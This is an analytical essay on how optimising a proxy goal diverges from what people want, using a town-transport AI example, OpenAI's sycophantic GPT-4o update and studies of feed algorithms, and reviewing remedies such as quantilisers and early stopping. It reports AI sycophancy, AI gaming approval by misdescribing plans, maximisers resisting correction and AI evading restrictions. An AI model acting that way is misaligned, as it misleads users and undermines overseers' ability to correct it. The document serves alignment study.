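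In all these tests, the researchers knew what was missing because they had chosen or written the instructions themselves. Some gaps are easy to see. If a user tells a coding agent to delete the failed workspace and there are three, the agent can list them and ask which one. "Faster, more reliable journeys" has no such obvious gap. An agent trained to ask about vague instructions might ask the council which routes to start with, and then open the quiet street without asking whether anyone there minded.

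## Why the mismatch is hard to detect

Even if the AI never asks, the council could catch the problem by looking at the results. It reviews them every three months, but for two years it finds nothing wrong. Its reports measure the same things the AI is trying to improve. The first changes help, and after that the averages hide a few heavy losses. Some harms appear late or go unrecorded, and residents' wishes change along with the town. The council could test for each of these problems, but someone would first have to suspect that a project with good figures was failing.

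### Reports in the goal's own terms

The quarterly report lists average journey time, punctuality and the number of complaints about delays. All three come from the phrase "faster, more reliable journeys", so they improve whenever the AI achieves that goal, whether or not residents are better off. The way to test for a mismatch is to ask residents a question that isn't derived from the goal. For example, most would say yes if asked, "Would you go back to the streets and buses of two years ago if you could?"

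On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had passed checks with this weakness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together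 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied on side-by-side preferences, how much people used the model, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's specification discourages it.

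Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found that it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. On either account, people noticed a problem by talking to the model, and the company gave more weight to the A/B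 results.

The public noticed the flattery at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to an earlier version. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before each release, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to try some versions on volunteers first.

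### A good start

The council's praise for the AI is deserved in the town's first months, because true value rises until the spare resources run out. True value then falls, but a council that compares every review with the starting point will keep finding an improvement until the AI has made most of its gain in score.

A better test is to ask residents the same outside question at every review and compare the answers with the best result so far. If the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving, the council should pause. It may still not notice when true value starts to fall, because the decline is gradual at first. Between summary scores of 10 and 12, true value falls only from 20 to 19.5. A survey of 400 of the 1,000 residents is accurate to within about three percentage points, so a drop in satisfaction from 80 to 78 per cent could easily go unnoticed.

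Comparing each version only with the one before it has a different weakness, because the standard changes with each version. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Anyone who compared HH only with GG would have underestimated how much more sycophantic the chatbot had become.

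### What averages conceal

Suppose 970 residents each save three minutes a day and the other 30 each lose an hour. The average resident saves just over a minute, so the report shows an improvement. If those 30 then stop travelling, the average saving among people who still travel rises to three minutes. The council can test for this by breaking down its results by street, age and access to a car, and by counting the people who no longer travel.

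Averages over different kinds of content can mislead in the same way. Social media companies mostly rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the tweet's leaning and its hostility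 to the other side.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

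Twitter's internal A/B tests had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Users' stated preferences, averaged over all tweets, also slightly favour the algorithm. The mismatch appears only in political tweets, where users wanted the algorithm's selections less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

Milli and colleagues then ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preference, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who asked for a more pleasant feed would have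 got one partly by seeing fewer tweets from their political opponents, which they may or may not have wanted.

So stated preferences are another proxy, with gaps of their own. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility helped, because the feed then contained much less hostility and readers did not see more of their own side. This part of the study was exploratory and used a limited pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

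Differences between groups of people can be just as large. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users said they valued with the values expressed in posts that the algorithm promoted on X (formerly Twitter). A correlation of 1 would mean that the algorithm most favoured the values each person held most strongly. The average was −0.15, although the accounts people had chosen to follow did reflect their values (0.30). The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans. The average alone would not have shown how differently the algorithm treated the two groups.

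Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly to blame. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people, especially Democrats, often reply to posts that conflict with their values. The algorithm may count these replies as interest and show people more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation directly.

When the group that suffers is very small, even a careful breakdown of the results may miss it. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused the symptoms. At that rate, a test on 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If an update doubled that number to fourteen, the company would see the increase only if it was counting these cases,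 and chance alone could still explain it.

### Harms that come late

Some harms develop slowly and don't appear in a quarterly report on journeys. A woman on a newly opened street may sleep badly for a year before her health suffers. A man who stops walking to the shops because the crossings take so long loses his strength gradually, and the bakery he used to visit closes in the third year. The residents who hate the changes most may also move away, so the next survey leaves them out and satisfaction appears to recover. To test for late harms, the council would need to follow the same residents for several years, including those who leave, and keep some similar streets unchanged for comparison.

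OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the April update, attributes the failure to a focus on short-term feedback that neglected how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of one answer, so it can miss any harm from constant agreement that builds up over many conversations.

At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis or how common such crises are, but they do show a kind of harm that the company's measures of success did not capture.

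One of those measures may even have counted some of the harm as success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use the chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them. But a company that treats daily return as a sign of a useful product will count some of its unhappiest users as successes.

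### Wants that change along with the town

Suppose the council keeps the fast roads and asks again after five years. Families have bought second cars, parents drive their children to school, and some people have taken jobs they could not reach by bus. Most now say they don't want the old streets back. They mean it, but their answer is weak evidence that the policy was right. If the council had built an excellent bus service instead, many of the same people would have sold a car and would defend the buses.

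The more often bad policies win approval, the less later approval shows that a policy was good. Suppose a good policy has majority support after five years 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one 80 per cent of the time. A council that started out 50 per cent confident that its policy was good should be only 53 per cent confident after seeing majority support.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* makes the general argument that people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, so they do not arrive with fixed preferences for it to discover. Optimising for engagement can change beliefs and tastes, and optimising for efficiency can change routines. A system that then satisfies people's revealed preferences is partly satisfying preferences it produced.

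Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found experimental evidence that such changes can outlast their cause. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off.

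A company that tested its algorithm only by switching it off might therefore conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone. The town council would make the same mistake if it closed the residential streets to through traffic for a month, saw no change in residents' opinions, and decided that the AI had not affected what people wanted.

The experiment measured political opinions, which are not quite the same as wants. People who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also be easier or harder to influence than the rest. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people supported or on hostility between the parties. The finding that applies to the town is that removing a cause does not necessarily undo its effects.

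ChatGPT's users provide a less controlled example. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some of them campaigned to get the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign. In about 27 per cent, the writer was attached to the model as if to a friend or companion. In about 13 per cent, the writer depended on it in practice, for instance because they had built working routines around its quirks. Nobody could have had either reason before using the model. OpenAI (2026) says that it restored access after some paying customers asked for more time to move their work elsewhere, and announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that by then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The posts come from people who cared enough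 to campaign, so they are weak evidence about users in general.

A new want can still be genuine. The nurse who comes to love cycling along the canal also acquires her preference by trying something, and few people would object to that. Her case differs from the drivers' because she could go back to her car, while a resident who approves of driving after losing the bus cannot go back to the bus.

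The council has to start its test before the policy takes effect. It should record what people want and what they would hate to get used to, and it should leave some neighbourhoods unchanged. If people there are just as fond of their quiet streets and slow buses as people elsewhere are of the changes, the approval elsewhere is probably mostly habit.

### Why random checks miss the worst plan

The council might try to avoid this by inspecting plans before the AI carries one out. Suppose the AI always chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 possible plans. One plan is disastrous, but an error in the goal gives it the highest score, so the AI will choose it. If inspectors pick 50 plans at random and study them closely, they have only a 5 per cent chance of finding the disastrous one. They would need to inspect 950 to have a 95 per cent chance.

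The inspectors' report would be accurate, since nearly all the plans are fine. If the council chose one by lottery, the risk of disaster would be one in a thousand. Random inspection works in a factory because customers get ordinary items from the production line. But the town gets the plan with the most extreme score, and we learn little about that plan from a random sample.

The theorem by Cross and colleagues about goals that are wrong on a single outcome leads to the same conclusion. If people consider no plan perfect, evaluators can rule out every such goal only by confirming that the AI is right about all 1,000 plans, and they cannot do that with a sample of 50.

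Inspecting the plans with the highest scores is much better. In this example, the inspectors would see the disastrous plan first. But this works only if they can recognise a disaster on paper. The AI will also offer the next plan as soon as they reject one. If the top 20 plans all exploit the same gap in the goal, and the inspectors miss one such flaw in ten, there is an 88 per cent chance that they approve a flawed plan before they reach a sound one.

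OpenAI ran its A/B tests with real users on the same model it later released, but it measured the wrong things. A council has to both examine the plan it will actually use and judge that plan by criteria the AI was not trying to satisfy.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance how far an AI can pursue its goal before it starts to do harm, because measuring the errors in the goal would require a mathematical statement of what people really want. They also consider harm the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the goal leaves open. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

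A council can find out what people think of a particular street by asking them, without a formula for their wants, so the first step in this argument needs qualifying. Gao and colleagues found the turning point, where more optimisation began to make results worse, by comparing their reward models' scores with those of a stand-in for human judgement. A curve fitted to weaker optimisation also predicted the results of stronger optimisation. But they could consult their stand-in as often as they liked, on any answer the model produced. Residents can judge only the streets they have seen or can clearly imagine, so their answers are least informative about the unfamiliar plans that a strong search finds. In the town example, we know the turning point is at a score of 10 only because the example includes the true value.

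A limit is also hard to set if nobody knows where the breaking point is, because nobody can then judge how large a safety margin to leave. A limit still lowers the risk, but we cannot tell from the argument for having one whether a given limit is far too strict or far too loose.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider a more extreme version of the question, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no side, but examine what a theoretical model would have to contain for us to use it to judge whether one common argument for the hypothesis is sound.

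- The things people care about, such as happiness or harm, cannot be basic units of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" teaches nothing about how hard it is to define them.
- The AI must be able to alter or take apart almost anything.
- Extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way round its restrictions, such as acting through people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using effects that its designers did not foresee.

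The model must also aim to represent the real world. To support rigorous proof, it must be simple enough for experts to work out the best strategy for each goal. Each of the other requirements makes a model more complicated, so one that meets them all may be impossible to analyse. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require building the dangerous AI. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the risk, if there is one.

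Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and acknowledge that researchers might split the problem into manageable parts. Their list is also useful for smaller questions. For example, a traffic simulator in which every resident always travels cannot predict that a woman will stop going out, however accurately it models the junctions.

Ordinary institutions may not catch a failing measure in time, so it still helps to find the breaking point in advance. Users abandon bad products, regulators step in, competitors do better and voters remove councillors, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that such pressures work only under certain conditions. People must deal with the same parties repeatedly, know who is responsible and be able to punish them, all before the damage builds up. AI systems often act through intermediaries, and their developers can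 change them within days, while institutions take months or years to respond. By the time the harm is undeniable, people may depend on the technology too much to remove it easily.

Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than presented. It cites Milli and colleagues to support the claim that recommendation algorithms have measurably increased polarisation. Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt just after reading individual tweets, and they warn that the effects may not last. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties after seven weeks.

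The GPT-4o episode gives the objection real support, since OpenAI began its rollback three days after completing the release. But the circumstances were favourable, because anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation, very many people were using the chatbot, and the company could restore the old version in a day. The milder flattery in GG remained, and a less validating default model did not arrive until August. Institutions seem fairly good at catching sudden, obvious and reversible failures, but worse at catching a slow decline, or one that mostly affects people with little influence.

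If the town's AI adjusts its plans every night and the council reviews them every three months, the AI completes about ninety rounds of optimisation between reviews. The location of the breaking point matters less if the council can tell soon afterwards that the AI has passed it, and can still go back.

### Evidence worth having

An outside question stays informative only while it is kept out of the AI's goal. If the council adds "Would you go back?" to the goal, the AI will start looking for ways to change the answer, some of which will not make the town better. Kovarik and colleagues similarly argue that repeatedly correcting an AI through human feedback amounts, in the long run, to maximising human approval. Even if the council never shows the AI the answers, rejecting plans until one does well on the question makes the question somewhat less informative. It would be sensible to hold a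 few questions in reserve.

People also notice things in a real outcome that they would not mention in a survey. Few residents mentioned quiet when the council asked about transport, but most of those on the street would mention it after two weeks of through traffic. Similarly, OpenAI's testers sensed a problem when they used the model, although they had no test for it. Timing matters, however. Two weeks gives people time to hear the traffic and is too short for them to buy a second car, but any harm to their health would take longer to show.

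Results by group help only if the council reaches the groups. Suppose twelve people live in the sheltered housing. A random survey of 100 of the 1,000 residents would miss all twelve about 28 per cent of the time, and would otherwise usually include only one or two of them, so the council should visit them and ask. Summaries of written answers also tend to lose unusual views. Checking many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If a council examines 20 groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Milli and colleagues corrected for this across the 26 outcomes they tested. A council without a statistician can treat a bad result for one group as a reason to investigate.

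Open complaints can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, users complained within days of a GPT-4o update that ChatGPT flattered them. But complaints are a less reliable guide to what to change. Later that year, other users complained that GPT-4o's replacement was cold, and an AI that simply tried to reduce complaints would have had to decide which group to disappoint.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because people don't complain about what they haven't noticed. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm was further from people's values than those people realised. Others notice but have no easy way to say so. The woman in the sheltered housing might well write to the council, but the form on its website is for reporting delayed journeys.

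## Ways to act on stated wishes without maximising a summary

Researchers have proposed several ways for the council to act on the survey without telling an AI to maximise one summary of it. Each weakens at least one step in the argument from the survey to the unhappy town, but requires something the council may not have.

### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to an AI whose goal people revise at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and either give the AI a new goal or switch it off. They should switch it off at once unless it is efficient, meaning that it reduces other features of the world no more than its gains require.

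People then have to name the right features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value added by a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the goal includes the most sensitive features, small gains in the score also raise true value, and people can update the goal before the AI has changed much.

In the town, true value is the sum of the four features and resources are the sum of their squares, so a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, speed and reliability (both at 4) have a sensitivity of 1/8, while quiet and access (both at 5) have a sensitivity of 1/10. "Faster, more reliable journeys" was therefore the right goal at first. It stopped being right when all four features reached 5, but the council mistakenly kept it.

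This scheme should bring improvement, but it can stall before the best state if several features are equally sensitive and the goal cannot include them all. To guarantee the best state, people must name the most and least sensitive features each time, and the AI must hold everything else fixed. Suppose the town has speed at 7, reliability and quiet at 5, and access at 1, for a true value of 18. Access is now the most sensitive feature and speed the least. An AI that maximises the sum of those two while holding reliability and quiet fixed will bring both to 5 and raise true value to 20.

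Neth objects that this requires measurements people don't have, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. The council would have to measure every feature and know how much each adds to true value, and the AI would have to hold quiet constant even though nobody measures it. Neth still accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes help.

The objection is strongest for features that nobody has thought of, because residents can't rank the Saturday market in a survey if nobody puts it on the list. For features already listed, the council needs only a rough order, which it could get by asking residents what they would most like more of now and engineers what each would cost. The AI must also change things slowly enough for people to respond, and it doesn't do so if it replans every night while the council reviews it every three months.

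### Stopping early

Neth considers a rule under which people build the best proxy they can, let the AI pursue it, stop it when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This rule requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much. It limits the decline but doesn't guarantee any gain, because things may get worse from the first day.

It can fail because some harms appear late and because life can get worse for unrelated reasons. If the town's largest employer closes, residents will be unhappier whatever the AI does, and the council may halt a project that was helping. Neth adds that institutions may have legal or other reasons to continue even when they can see the proxy failing.

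*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. The rule requires a limit, set in advance, on how far the proxy could differ from the true goal, but doesn't require anyone to monitor how life is going. The paper treats the two goals as directions in a space of possible behaviours and measures the difference as an angle. At 0 degrees, both goals rank all behaviours the same way.

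Training first moves straight towards higher proxy scores, which also raises the true score if the angle is below 90 degrees. Eventually the AI reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along that edge, where the true score may fall. From then on, it also has to change its behaviour more for each extra point. The rule is to stop when

(gain in score) / (change in behaviour) < sin(θ) × (fastest possible rate of gain),

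where θ is the largest angle people consider plausible. If θ is 30 degrees, the AI stops when its rate of gain drops below half of the maximum. Above that rate, every goal within the angle is still improving. Below it, at least one is getting worse.

The same geometry applies to the town, where the angle between the summary goal and true value is 45 degrees (sine 0.71). While there are resources to spare, the AI gains at the fastest possible rate. Once all four features reach 5, the rate drops to 0.71 of the maximum and keeps falling, so a council that knew the angle would stop the AI at the town's best state. A council that believed the angle was 30 degrees would stop the AI at a true value of 19.3. One that believed it was 10 degrees would stop it at 16.4, below the town's starting value of 18.

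Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, where they knew the true goal. More optimisation eventually lowered the true score in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But early stopping lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the AI stops as soon as continuing would lower the score on any goal within the angle, even though it would still raise the score on most of the others. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also suggest using such results to tell when an AI needs more information about the true goal. It could then ask people instead of stopping for good.

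The rule's weak point is the angle, which developers can estimate from the amount of training data or from expert judgement. But a feature that nobody mentions will not appear in the data and may not occur to the experts. If the estimate is too low, the AI can do as much harm in the worst case as it would without the rule.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself with a design called a *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those human planners might propose, weighted by how likely they are to propose them. It ranks the plans by its goal and picks one at random from the top share, for example the best 10 per cent.

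Suppose again that the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is a disaster, and that all the plans are equally likely. An AI that picks at random from the top 100 has a 1 per cent chance of picking it. In general, picking at random from the top share q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as picking at random from all the plans would. The expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times as great, however wrong the goal is. According to MIRI, Taylor proves that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

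The drawback is that the chosen plan is less good. In the table below, the score is accurate for every plan except the disaster. The plans' values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of disaster | Average value if it avoids disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 2.7 |
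| The highest score | 100% | (3.2 if there were no disastrous plan) |

The best share to choose from depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the disaster is worth −100, choosing from the top 10 per cent gains about 0.8 on average, while choosing from the top 1 per cent loses more than 7. If it is worth −1,000, choosing from the top 10 per cent also loses heavily, and the council would do better to leave the town as it is.

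The method also depends on ordinary plans being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people may forget to mention some failures when they set a goal, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. That assumption doesn't fit the town well, because human planners regularly drop little-used bus stops, and a quantiliser protects people from bizarre plans rather than ordinary ones. If 30 per cent of ordinary plans drop the stop outside the sheltered housing, and doing so raises the score, every plan in the top 10 per cent may drop it.

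Repeated choices add to the risk. An AI that takes an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster every night has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the ninety nights between council reviews. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it has to assume that the costs of those decisions are independent.

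A simpler design would accept any plan that scores above some threshold, but one such plan might be to build a second AI that maximises the score. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if ordinary plans rarely include it. Cross and colleagues suggest that quantilisers may also be easier to redirect when people discover an error in the goal, whereas a maximiser might try to prevent the correction.

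The RLHF penalty for straying from earlier behaviour is related to quantilisation, according to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*. But a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes training an actual quantiliser as an open problem. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and looks for designs that have no score to maximise.

### Keeping disagreement visible

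Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how a single learned score conceals disagreement, propose *distributional preference learning* as a remedy. Their model learns a range of scores for each option. One version learns an average and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of several fixed scores. The range represents differences between people, or between the standards they apply, so it does not disappear as the model is trained on more data.

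This gives developers a possible warning sign: the share of the variation in scores that the options explain. The share should fall when answers depend on information the model lacks. In the version with averages and variances, it was 0.89 for raters who judged helpfulness, 0.77 for raters who judged harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two sets of data combined. However, a developer with only the combined data would have nothing to compare 0.53 with, and in the other version the share was also 0.53 for harmlessness alone.

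A developer can also use the range to rank answers cautiously, by a score near the bottom of each answer's range instead of by its average. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it ranks lower on this method. With cautious ranking, the better of the two versions preferred the harmful answer in 13.4 per cent of the jailbreak tests, compared with 25.1 per cent for a standard reward model. Without cautious ranking, the same version preferred it in 32.1 per cent, so recording disagreement made the model safer only when the researchers used it to change the ranking. The cautious version was slightly less accurate about helpfulness than the standard model, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2.

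In the town's choice of transport schemes, the lowest value any group gives the trunk line is 0, and the lowest for the minibuses is 0.9, so a cautious AI would choose the minibuses. But to learn those values, the AI would need people's answers about other schemes too, because many different ranges of values fit an 80–20 split between these two. Someone also has to decide how far down the range to look. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the bottom 1 per cent. With that cutoff, the twelve people in the sheltered housing, who are 1.2 per cent of the town, would be just enough to count, but a group of eight would not.

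Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, that distributional preference learning can't show whether the same people lose every time, because it gives each option its own range. If two changes to the buses each harm 200 residents, the ranges look the same whether they harm the same 200 people twice or 400 people once.

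One method starts with many candidate models, each a guess at what some group wants. It puts people's comparisons in random order and goes through them one at a time, removing the candidates that disagree with each, until one candidate is left. If every remaining candidate disagrees with a comparison, they all stay. When the order begins with comparisons from a minority, the surviving candidate tends to suit that minority. Repeating the process many times therefore produces a varied set of survivors, which the method changes slightly at random to create the candidates for the next round. It doesn't need a record of which group each person belongs to.

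In one experiment, an agent could reach its goal through a top door or a bottom door, and two groups of simulated raters preferred different doors. The method found behaviour that suited each group, while a rival method suited only one. On the same jailbreak tests, the method preferred the harmful answer 17.6 per cent of the time without cautious ranking and 15.0 per cent with it.

The method produces a set of models, so someone still has to choose between them. A chatbot can use different models for different users, but the town has only one set of streets. The method looks for *Pareto-optimal* candidates, which are options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This excludes wasteful options but still allows terrible trade-offs. The AI's final state in the town, with no quiet and no access, is Pareto-optimal because the AI can increase quiet or access only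 by giving up speed or reliability.

### Several proxies at once

The council could also give the AI several proxies and rate each plan by its lowest score. This works well if the proxies go wrong on different plans. For example, the fault in the traffic model overrates one plan in a million. If the AI searches ten million plans using two separately built models, each with its own fault of this kind, the chance that both overrate the same plan is only about one in 100,000.

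Using several proxies works much less well if they all omit the same thing. Suppose the council sets separate goals for speed, reliability and quiet, and the AI raises whichever is lowest. All three end at 5.77, and access falls to 0. True value is then 17.3, above the 14.1 that the original goal leads to but below the 18 the town started with. Neth warns that a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure. Goals taken from the same survey are especially likely to share omissions.

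### Taking plans back to the people affected

With all of these methods, residents may still not find out how their street will change until it does. The council could require the AI to produce a specific plan, show it to the people it affects, and let them object before anything changes. The woman in the sheltered housing didn't mention her bus stop when she was surveyed about transport, but she probably would if she got a notice that the bus will no longer stop there.

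Specific plans also limit what people have agreed to, because someone who approves one car park hasn't asked for a second. Showing people a draft can improve it too, as group members' criticism improved the Habermas Machine's statements.

People can approve the plan for a road and then hate the road itself, so they also need a way to contest the results. This might include a named official, a deadline for a reply, and a power to reverse the change. The council should ask for more agreement in advance when a change is hard to undo. It can restore a bus stop within days, for example, but it can't quickly replace a row of mature trees.

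The main drawback is time. If each of the 1,000 residents spends fifteen minutes on each of ten plans, that takes 2,500 hours, and residents can't vote on every change if an AI adjusts the signals every night. Delay also hurts people who cannot use the present bus service. The council could instead ask residents to approve limits, such as a maximum wait at crossings, and let the AI adjust the signals freely within them. These limits would work like the legal floors under quiet and access that kept the town better off than at the start.

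It is also unclear how much weight an objection should have. A majority vote would let the rest of the town overrule the twelve people in the sheltered housing. But if a plan needed the consent of all 100 people it affected, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, it would pass only 37 per cent of the time. A compromise would require the council to answer every objection publicly but let it go ahead anyway.

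Finally, approval can itself become a target. Neth regards it as proxy failure when models trained on human feedback become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it. If the town's AI learns from which plans pass, it may describe the loss of a bus stop as "a simpler route", or split an unpopular plan into ten small ones that nobody bothers to oppose. It would help if someone other than the AI wrote the notices about its plans and the council kept the approval results out of its training.

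### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Premise it attacks | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the goal | The summary omits or misstates things | A current ranking of what matters most | Nobody thinks to list a feature |
| Stopping when life gets worse | Checks in the summary's own terms pass | An independent sense of direction | Harms come late or have other causes |
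| Stopping at a set rate of gain | A strong search finds the gaps | A limit on how wrong the goal is | The limit is too low |
| Quantiliser | A strong search finds the gaps | A fairly safe range of ordinary plans | The harm is common in ordinary plans |
| Learning a range of scores | Combining statements loses information | Comparisons of many options | The same people lose repeatedly |
| Pareto methods | Combining statements loses information | Someone to choose from the set | The set includes terrible trade-offs |
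| Several proxies | The summary omits or misstates things | Proxies with unrelated errors | The proxies share an omission |
| Approving and contesting plans | Statements are partial evidence; checks in the summary's own terms pass | Time, and changes the council can undo | Approval becomes a target |

None of these directly attacks the premise about certainty, which calls for an AI that is unsure of its goal and asks.

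Some of the proposals work better together because they fail in different ways. When the top 20 plans all exploited the same gap, an AI that offered its top-ranked plans first had an 88 per cent chance of getting a flawed one past the inspectors. If it instead offers plans at random from the top 100, only a fifth are flawed. The inspectors catch nine in ten of those they see, so the chance that they approve a flawed plan falls to about 2 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors recognise the flaw. If they think it normal to drop a little-used bus stop, as planners often do, the plan will pass unless the people who use the stop get to see it.
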